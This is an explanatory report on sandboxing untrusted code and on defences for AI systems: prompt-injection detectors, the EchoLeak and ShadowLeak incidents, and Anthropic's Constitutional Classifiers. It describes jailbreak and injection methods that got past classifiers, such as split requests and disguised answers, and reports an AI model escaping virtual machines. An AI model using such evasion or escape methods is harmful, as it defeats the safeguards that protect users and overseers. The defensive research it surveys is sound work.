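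The maintainers consider vm2 suitable when a program needs this close connection and the code is fairly trusted, such as a company's internal tools or plugins from vetted authors. They also expect users to limit network and file access by other means, and to accept the remaining risk. Under those conditions the sandbox mostly guards against mistakes by colleagues and plugin authors who aren't trying to escape through an overlooked route, such as an error message.

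They strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from complete strangers. By that standard, the shop could use vm2 for discount rules that its own staff write, but not for rules from anyone who opens a seller's account.

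## Capability restriction: isolating code and limiting what it holds

After giving up on pysandbox, Stinner used a notice on its code repository to tell people to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" That means treating the interpreter itself as untrusted and putting the barrier between it and the rest of the computer.

A barrier in the operating system has much less to cover than one inside Python. An operating system runs a program as a process with its own memory. The process can do calculations and rearrange its own data without help, but to open a file, contact another computer or start another program, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. Python's objects link to one another in too many ways to list, but Linux has only a few hundred system calls, so a programmer can list the permitted ones and have the kernel refuse the rest.

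### A discount rule in its own process

The shop could run a seller's discount rule this way using seccomp, which became part of Linux in 2005, according to *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024). The shop's program starts a second process containing a Python interpreter. That process loads everything the rule will need, because it won't be able to open files later, and then gives the kernel a filter. It receives the seller's rule and a copy of the basket only after that, through a pipe, which is a channel between the two processes. The rule works out a price, and the process sends it back through the pipe and exits.

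*Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the Linux kernel's official guide, describes the filter as a small program that the kernel runs on every system call the process makes. The filter receives the call's identifying number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or ends the process. Any process that this one starts has the same filter. A process can add more filters, but the kernel always applies the strictest result, so an extra filter can't loosen the rules.

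For the discount rule, the list might allow reading from the pipe, writing to it, allocating memory and exiting. The filter never examines the seller's Python, but it would have closed the hole in pysandbox that let error messages quote forbidden files. The function that prints those messages has to open the file with a system call, which the kernel would refuse. New Python features don't add anything to the list, so the shop wouldn't face vm2's problem of checking every release of the language for new ways to escape.

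The kernel's guide states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for building one. A seccomp filter can't check which file a process is opening, because the process passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name and the filter can't look up what is stored there. The kernel's developers restricted filters this way because the process could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it.

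A filter also doesn't limit how long permitted code runs. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, by healeycodes, builds a small sandbox from a separate process and seccomp, and adds a time limit because an endless loop would otherwise tie up the processor.

### Deciding what to allow

An allowlist of system calls is feasible but hard to get right. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to restrict a 115-line program that checked whether a remote server was reachable and kept a log. Six produced a working sandbox, all using allowlists, but no two were alike. The lists ranged from nine system calls to 27.

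Two of the six developers used a tool that records a program's system calls and allowed everything it recorded, including calls needed only at startup. Their filters would have let an attacker who took over the program read files and start other programs. Two developers also forgot the call the program uses to exit after an error. One developer had ChatGPT write the filter from a recording that didn't include the call for renaming a full log file, because the log hadn't filled up yet.

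Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to generalize from. But these developers had used seccomp before, and the program was far simpler than a Python interpreter. Their difficulty may help explain why fewer than 1% of the software packages in an earlier survey directly used mechanisms like seccomp.

Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, told other Python developers that a sandbox that denies everything is fairly easy to build but fairly useless. He wrote that the hard part is "allow these activities, but no others", because code can often use one kind of access to gain more.

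### Two intermediate designs

Seccomp works only on Linux. When Coghlan said that operating-system sandboxes were more secure but not portable, Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, replied that he didn't believe in portable security.

PyPy's developers had tried to provide it. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, can produce a special interpreter that makes no system calls except to exchange messages with a controller, a trusted program in another process. When sandboxed code tries to open a file, the interpreter sends the request to the controller and waits for an answer. The controller can refuse, or it can supply the contents of a file in an imaginary folder.

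Armin Rigo redesigned the system in 2019 and described the new design in a message that Gonzalez (2019) quotes in *Sandbox 2*. The controller now behaved much like a kernel. It received each system call in its original form and could read or change the sandboxed process's memory to answer it. This made the sandbox more flexible, but the controller had to handle more operations correctly. PyPy's documentation describes the original version as unmaintained and the new one as still in progress.

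isolated-vm, the library that Simek recommended in place of vm2, keeps untrusted JavaScript in the same process but in its own memory. Numbers and strings cross between the two sides freely, and the programmer has to copy most other data or convert it to a form that can cross. The seller's rule would get a copy of the basket with no links back to the shop's objects.

The library also has objects that refer to things on the other side of the isolation boundary. If the shop accidentally passed one of these to a seller's rule, an attacker could usually take over the whole process easily. Hostile code can also crash the engine by using up its memory. The documentation therefore advises running untrusted code in a separate process from anything critical. It lists the project as in maintenance mode, with no plan for the larger changes its author thinks it needs.

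### Containers and virtual machines

Cloud services that run customers' code put more layers around the process. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes the main types. A container gives a program its own view of the system and a limited share of the computer's resources but still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated hardware. This isolates code better than a container does, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. A microVM such as Amazon's Firecracker simulates only a few devices, which makes it nearly as light as a container and leaves less software to attack.

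Google's gVisor is a program that acts as a kernel for the container and handles most system calls itself. It doesn't support every call, so some software won't run on it (*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, 2025).

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running untrusted code, such as Python written by an AI model. Seccomp filters limited Firecracker itself to 55 system calls and gVisor to 84. An attacker who broke out of the virtual machine and took over Firecracker could therefore still make only those 55 calls.

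In the two years to May 2026, the five isolation engines behind these products had a total of 11 published vulnerabilities, compared with about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. Sandboxed code could never reach many of the kernel vulnerabilities, but the difference is still a reason to keep untrusted code away from the kernel.

All four vulnerabilities in runc, a widely used container engine, allowed some form of escape, while none of the three in gVisor did. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, both microVM engines, had two each, and three of those four could have allowed an escape. The fifth engine had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't treat this as evidence that it is secure, because hardly anyone had tested it.

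Advisory counts are only a rough guide, but vm2's 45 in 2026 alone are far more than these, as one would expect from the designs.

The way a product uses its engine can undo much of the benefit. Daytona, which runs code in containers, started them in a privileged mode that switched off the default seccomp filter. Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, hadn't updated its copy of the engine for more than 15 months.

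Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that the AI model GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times through bugs in the isolating layers, some of them previously unknown. Firecracker may be harder to escape because it leaves out much of the hardware that an ordinary virtual machine simulates. Even so, a company that runs code from skilled attackers, human or AI, shouldn't assume that one virtual machine will contain it.

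### The confused deputy

Isolation limits what a program can do, but even a program with few powers can use them for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded statistics about its use in a file in its own directory. Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write to that directory, and the company also kept its billing records there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

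Hardy considers having the compiler check the file names that customers supply. It couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could use a blocklist to refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared, which is the usual weakness of blocklists.

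Hardy saw the underlying problem as the compiler acting for two parties with no way to specify to the operating system which one it was acting for. It wrote the statistics on Tymshare's authority and the debugging information on the customer's, but the operating system only checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. Tymshare added a way for programs to specify which authority they were using. Some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file grew to include 14 ANDs and ORs.

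Hardy solved this with capabilities in Saltzer and Schroeder's narrow sense of unforgeable tickets, which here also identify the file. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging information would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. The customer would have no capability for the billing file and so couldn't pass one to the compiler, which wouldn't have to check anything.

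Ordinary systems can do something similar. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program with few powers opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher isn't allowed to open the billing file, the attempt fails before the compiler is involved. This works well with seccomp, whose filters can't check file names but can restrict a process to particular files that are already open.

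### Object capabilities in JavaScript

Some programming languages and libraries apply the same principle to objects. A program can use only the objects it creates, the objects it receives and whatever it can reach through them. The Python sandboxes and vm2 tried to cut or guard the links from harmless objects to powerful ones. An object-capability system aims to ensure that those links lead to no powerful object unless somebody has deliberately passed one in.

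Hardened JavaScript works this way. SES, the library that adds it to ordinary JavaScript engines, continues a Google project called Caja. To use it for discount rules, the shop would first call `lockdown`, which freezes the built-in objects that all JavaScript programs share, so that a seller's rule can't replace a standard function with its own. The shop would then create a compartment, a separate environment for the rule. A new compartment has no functions for using files, accessing the network or reading the clock, so code inside it can do little more than calculate.

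The shop then decides what to add to the compartment. For example, it could pass in a frozen object that describes the basket, and the rule would read it directly and return a price immediately, with no copying between processes. A rule can still turn text into new code, but that code runs in the same compartment with the same powers.

Engineers from an outside firm examined SES for four weeks in June 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. A group search for bugs the next month found no critical flaws. These results are encouraging, but they are five years old and come from the project's own reports. They also don't cover mistakes in the objects that a shop might pass in.

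SES doesn't limit running time or memory. It also depends on the JavaScript engine having no unexpected features that expose changeable objects. Node has one, an extra property on some promises, so SES does not run alongside the module that causes it. New engine features are still a risk, though SES shares far fewer objects with untrusted code than vm2 does.

The design software company Figma took a related approach, running plugins inside its page with a library called the Realms shim. Figma's *an update on plugin security* reports that after researchers found vulnerabilities in the shim, the company replaced it with a small JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Figma found no evidence that any plugin had exploited the flaws.

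### WebAssembly imports

A WebAssembly program, called a module, can't make system calls. According to the security guide for Wasmtime, a runtime that executes these modules, a module can affect the outside world only through its imports, which are functions that the host program has explicitly linked to it. A module also can't use an arbitrary memory address, because every address it uses is a position within its own block of memory, and the runtime keeps the module inside that block.

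If the shop compiled an interpreter to WebAssembly and linked it to only two outside functions, one for reading the basket and one for returning a price, a seller's rule running in that interpreter could do nothing else. WASI, a standard set of imports for tasks such as reading files, follows the same principle. A module can open files only in the folders the host has given it, even if the host can open any file on the computer.

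WASI's documentation argues that this makes its sandboxing stronger than ordinary process isolation, since a process usually starts with all its user's permissions. That is true of the default settings. But the import rule holds only if the runtime enforces it correctly, and a module that escapes the runtime gets the host process's permissions.

*Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were critical and could have let a module escape its sandbox. Wasmtime's developers found 11 of the 12 themselves in three weeks, using AI tools.

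One of the critical bugs was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified, or mathematically proved correct. The compiler had since changed, but nobody had updated the proof's model of it. When the developers updated the model, the check found the bug. Neither critical bug affected people using the most common compiler on the most common type of processor.

These were errors in implementing a simple rule, and the developers could fix them without changing what modules may do. Stinner could rarely do that with pysandbox.

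### Misusing permitted powers

A sandbox can work perfectly and still let a seller cheat. The discount rule has to return a price, and a dishonest seller's rule could return a negative one, so that the shop pays the customer. Seccomp, SES and WebAssembly would all allow this because the rule is supposed to return a price. The shop has to check the returned price, which is easy here because it knows roughly what a basket should cost.

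Broader powers are harder to supervise. Suppose the shop lets rules email customers about their discounts. If it gave them a function that sends any text to any address, a seller could use the shop to send spam. Sending one fixed message to the basket's owner would be enough, and much less risky. The shop can narrow the power like this because it knows in advance what the emails are for. With an AI agent that reads its owner's messages and writes replies, the purpose of each email often isn't known in advance.

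## Detectors for prompt injection

Suppose the shop gives its customer service staff an agent of this kind, which reads incoming emails, looks up orders and writes replies. Anyone can email the shop and try to slip the agent an instruction, such as to put another customer's address in its reply. The shop can't limit the agent to one fixed message, as it could with the discount rules, and the agent needs access to orders to answer most questions. Many developers therefore add a detector, a classifier that checks text for injected instructions.

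### From labelled examples to a score

Developers train a detector on texts labelled as harmless or hostile. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) describe building one from about 20,000 English examples, roughly half of them harmless. The harmless half included questions that people had asked chatbots and tasks that applications send to models, such as summarizing a passage. For the hostile examples, they took similar tasks and added an unrelated instruction to the passage, and they also used entries from a public hacking competition. They then trained existing language models to tell the two groups apart.

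The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. The usual default is halfway up the score range, which makes sense only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad.

Unlike a list of banned phrases, a detector can flag new wordings because it learns features that many attacks share. To test this, Jacob and colleagues varied the phrases that many injections use to tell the model to drop its original task. They used ten in training and eleven different ones in the test, so memorizing the training phrases would not have helped a detector. The kinds of attack were much the same in both sets, so the test measures how well a detector handles new wordings more than how well it handles new kinds of attack.

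Fixed patterns catch at most 35% to 45% of subtle injections in outside content, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). The estimate is based on three collections of attacks that the paper's developers hadn't used to design their own detector.

Some detectors examine the model they protect instead of the text alone. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes large sets of numbers, which tend to differ when the prompt contains an injected instruction. *PIShield* (2025) describes a classifier that uses this difference, and Microsoft researchers developed a similar method called TaskTracker.

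This approach can wrongly flag harmless text that contains instructions. A supplier's email may ask the shop to confirm a delivery date, and a user manual consists almost entirely of instructions. *PIShield* lists these false positives among its limitations and relates them to the difficulty of defining prompt injection. The wording alone often doesn't show whether an instruction is an attack, as with Willison's email asking for sales figures.

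### Where the detector goes

The shop could run a detector on every email before passing it to the model. Or the model's provider could check everything it receives, which would protect all its customers' applications at once. Jacob and colleagues consider the second option harder because the provider handles a vast number of ordinary chatbot conversations. A detector trained only on application data often flags these conversations, even though they almost never contain injections, since people have little reason to attack themselves. Adding conversations to the training data greatly reduced these false alarms.

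An agent that uses a web browser reads new text on every page, so checking the user's first message isn't enough. A detector can examine the screen while the agent works and stop the agent before its next action. OpenAI took this approach with Operator, an agent that could shop or manage email through a browser. If the detector flagged a possible injection, Operator paused and asked the user whether to continue.

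The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how the application responds to a flag. A user can dismiss an unnecessary question in a few seconds, but if a shop deletes flagged emails, a customer may never get an answer.

### A million documents a day

Suppose a detector checks a million documents a day, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

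attacks caught = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one flagged document in 500 is an attack. Staff who reviewed every flagged document would spend nearly the whole day on harmless ones and would probably start dismissing alerts without much thought.

The base-rate problem is that when attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless text produces far more false alarms than real detections. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more attack every ten days, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would prevent about 4,500 false alarms every day.

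Jacob and colleagues therefore decided first how many false positives to accept, and only then set the threshold. They did this for their own detector, also called PromptShield, and for several existing ones, including Meta's PromptGuard. Applied to the same million documents, their results would look like this:

| Harmless documents flagged | False alarms a day | Attacks PromptShield catches, out of 10 | Attacks PromptGuard catches, out of 10 |
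|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

PromptShield misses more than half the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which still means 500 false alarms a day if a system receives a million benign prompts. Its detection looks nearly good enough at a false-positive rate of 1%.

This drop does not show up in a common summary measure, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. PromptShield's figure is 99.8%, but the measure averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag too much harmless text to be usable.

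Measured detection rates also depend heavily on the test data. Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, while Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless text. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any provider would accept blocking 3% of harmless use.

The comparison somewhat favours PromptShield. Its developers trained it on data they had assembled in much the same way as the test data, which the other detectors' developers could not do. Its best version has about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), against PromptGuard's 279 million, so it needs much more computing power. But better training data evidently helps, because a version smaller than PromptGuard caught 43% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than twice as many as any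 earlier detector in the test.

Some of the absolute figures are probably too high. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds for all the detectors using the test data, and acknowledged that they should have used separate data. They also left out multi-turn conversations and attacks that a computer refines automatically. A company that deployed PromptShield would have to set the threshold before seeing the day's documents, and attackers could use the methods that the test left out.

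### Rates from the companies

Microsoft (2025) says its detector, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updated with new ones. It is a separate project from PromptShield. Applications that use Prompt Shields must block flagged prompts or defend against them in some other way, and a company's security staff can see the alerts alongside their other warnings. Microsoft gave no detection or false-positive rate. Google has announced autonomous systems that detect and respond to threats in real time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

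OpenAI tested Operator's monitor on 77 injection attempts from its own red-teaming sessions, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The monitor missed one attempt, which OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) calls borderline and says Operator resisted. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%.

These rates are close to those in the worked example. If 10 screens in a million were hostile, the monitor would wrongly interrupt users about 3,400 times, and only about one alert in 340 would be real. OpenAI also reported 90% precision, meaning nine in ten alerts were correct, but precision depends on how common attacks are, and they are far more common in a test set than in ordinary browsing.

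The monitor's detection rate was 79% until one red-teaming session turned up new attacks. OpenAI then updated the monitor and raised the rate to 99% within a day. Such quick repairs are an advantage over retraining the agent. Still, 79% may better indicate how well the monitor would detect attacks its developers hadn't yet seen.

The 2026 figures mostly measure how often attacks succeed against the whole system, including anything the model has learned about ignoring injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With safeguards on, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts averaged 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

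In Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, which cites the model's system card of May 2026. The safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though they may include more than a detector. No attack on its successor, Opus 5, succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

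That is rapid progress, and it weakens any argument based on the poor detectors of early 2025. But an attack success rate doesn't separate the detector's contribution from the model's or show how much harmless work the safeguards interrupt.

### A hundred tries

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with each email and sends 100. If the tries are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

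1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Such persistence is why Willison objects to filters that stop 99% of attacks. A 1% failure rate is also realistic. PYMNTS reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques against Anthropic's defences, and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

Tries are independent when the result of one has no connection with the result of the next. Real tries aren't independent, as Gray Swan's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, illustrate. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If tries at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases with ten tries and 99% with 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

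One likely reason is that an average hides differences between targets. If one agent in 100 always obeys injected instructions and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who keeps trying the same agent gains nothing after the first email. Resending the same text may not be a new try either, because a detector will normally give it the same score.

Other differences help the attacker. An attacker who sees an email fail can reword the next one, so later tries may have a better chance than the first. If the detector can be downloaded, an attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting anyone. An email that gets past a widely used detector at one company will probably get past it at every company that uses the same version.

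Defenders can also learn from the failed attempts they notice, as OpenAI did when it updated Operator's monitor. For these reasons, the 63% figure only illustrates how quickly small risks add up, and the formula is not suited to predicting how long a particular system will last.

Safeguards can become much less effective against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat also reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attackers make this many attempts when they have a reason to. In Microsoft's public competition to test defences, just over 800 participants submitted more than 370,000 prompts, an average of roughly 450 each.

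Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have defeated most published detectors. *PIShield* reports good results even against strong adaptive attacks, but its developers ran those tests themselves, and outsiders who want to break a detector may try attacks its developers didn't think of.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search the emails and files its user has access to. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, later named EchoLeak. An attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could send confidential information from the employee's emails and files to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

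*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an email from researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection, as well as other safeguards that should have kept the information from leaking.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This separates strangers' text from company files again, but Copilot may then miss an outside email that the employee needs.

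The incident shows that a single miss could matter a lot, because Copilot could read a stranger's email, access confidential files and pass information out. Once the email got past the classifier, only the remaining safeguards protected the files from the attacker. One failure isn't enough to establish the classifier's detection rate, however, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many hostile emails it had stopped.

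In June 2025 researchers reported a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A hostile email could use it to expose data from a connected Gmail inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a public campaign.

### One layer among several

The companies that deploy detectors mostly agree that detectors will miss attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) goes further, saying that systems which classify inputs as hostile or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks. Early injections gave the model blunt orders, but the most effective ones now resemble fraudsters' stories, with a plausible background and a reason for the request. One email from 2025 that outside researchers reported to OpenAI worked half the time in testing. Recognizing such an email is as hard as recognizing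 a lie, and the detector often lacks the information needed to do so.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. A company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so it limits how much each worker can refund. The shop could likewise cap refunds in its payment software, and the cap would apply even if an email fooled both the detector and the agent.

Microsoft makes a similar distinction between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It classes Prompt Shields as probabilistic, and access controls on documents and blocks on known ways of sending data out as deterministic. It relies on the user's approval for actions that neither kind of defence protects well enough. For example, Outlook's Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft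 also advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company combined these methods in an agent that could browse the web and run code. It trained the model to ignore injected instructions and added automated monitors. The agent asked for confirmation before certain actions, and it paused on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also restricted the agent's network access and turned off its memory of earlier conversations, so that an attacker couldn't extract anything from it.

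Some evidence suggests that the layers complement each other. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. The injections succeeded in 62% of them with no protection and in 23% after training and other changes. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and the monitor caught it.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. If a detector misses one attack in ten and the model follows one in ten, one in a hundred will succeed if the two failures are unrelated. But an email that looks like an ordinary business request may get past both, especially if the detector is itself a language model, as NIST warned. The same email may also convince a user who is asked to confirm the action. The limit on refunds doesn't have this weakness, because the payment software applies it without reading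 the email.

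## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A cap on refunds works because the harm comes after the model has written its answer, when another program acts on it. But if somebody asks a model how to make a nerve agent, the answer itself can be harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a filter called Constitutional Classifiers to stop them from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published detailed tests of the filter, including several failures, and it is probably the strongest public case for a filter trained on examples.

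### Why the filter has to judge meaning

A request for a weapon recipe isn't an injection, because users are supposed to give the model instructions and the model correctly treats the request as one. Separating instructions from data, as prepared statements do, therefore wouldn't stop the request.

Capability restriction would mean a model that knows less chemistry and biology, but that knowledge is also useful in medicine and teaching. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) present the filter as a way to offer scientifically capable models widely. The filter then has to separate acceptable requests from dangerous ones by meaning rather than wording alone, because a dangerous question may use only everyday words and a school chemistry lesson may mention poisons. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example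 of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks rather than trying to stop every leak. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions on a subject. The researchers reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that people without training can't recognize a wrong answer, so such people would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. A trick that extracts one answer is of limited use to them. Willison's objection to filters that stop 99% of attacks is therefore weaker here than for an email agent, where one success may expose a company's files.

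### From written rules to a score

The process starts with a constitution, which here means a list of rules in ordinary English that describe allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

Anthropic's researchers then have a language model write the training examples. They use a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so that it doesn't refuse to write the harmful examples. It writes questions on every topic in the constitution, with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To reduce false positives, they add harmless questions written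 by contractors.

The researchers use these examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users read an answer as it appears, but the system can't take back words they have already read, so the classifier has to detect a harmful answer early.

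Because Anthropic's researchers describe a subject instead of listing patterns, they can change what the classifier blocks by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. Anthropic did this in 2026 for the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model. The company consulted internal and external experts and described the acceptable uses in more detail, and the new classifier blocked far fewer harmless questions. Like a blocklist, however, the system still allows anything it doesn't recognize as prohibited.

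### The prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a way to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

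To grade the answers, the researchers asked a model without safeguards the same questions and listed the main points of its responses. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

None of the 113 reports received passing grades on all ten questions, and nine received them on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report received passing grades on more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

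The researchers also ran a sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the system removed. About 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer to only 16%, because participants had often reworded the questions so much that they changed their meaning somewhat.

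These results are weak evidence of how a usable product would perform, because the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and a filter that refused everything would have done even better in the test.

The participants had the most success by exploiting the grading. Some asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions, and others obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points. One reported jailbreak seemed universal but depended on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

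Sharma and colleagues also considered how much partial success would help an attacker. They assumed that the attacker gets a detailed answer at each step of a project 60% of the time, like their best participant. If a project has ten steps and incomplete answers are useless, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is small:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

An attacker who sends a hundred emails to an agent needs only one to work, but here the attacker has to succeed at every step, so more steps make failure more likely. Sharma and colleagues offer their model only as an illustration, since incomplete answers may help and the steps aren't really independent. A jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next.

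### A usable version and a public challenge

To reduce the refusals, the researchers wrote more rules about allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training examples more. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model to save computing. They tested this version only with rules about chemical weapons. The success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

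The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which weren't limited to chemical weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

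Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off and retrain the classifiers when it found a weakness. But a real attacker has longer than a week and no reason to report a success.

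### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic published a second system in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that had worked against the first. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately. The other makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who has read the question can understand it. The first system's output classifier was given only the answer.

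These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the difference between the two because it suggested that attackers could develop methods that did less damage to the answers.

The first change was an exchange classifier, which scores the question and answer together as the model writes. It needed about 50% more computing than the original pair of classifiers because it used a larger model to check the answers.

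To reduce the compute required, Anthropic added a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. In this version, it passed on about 10% of traffic.

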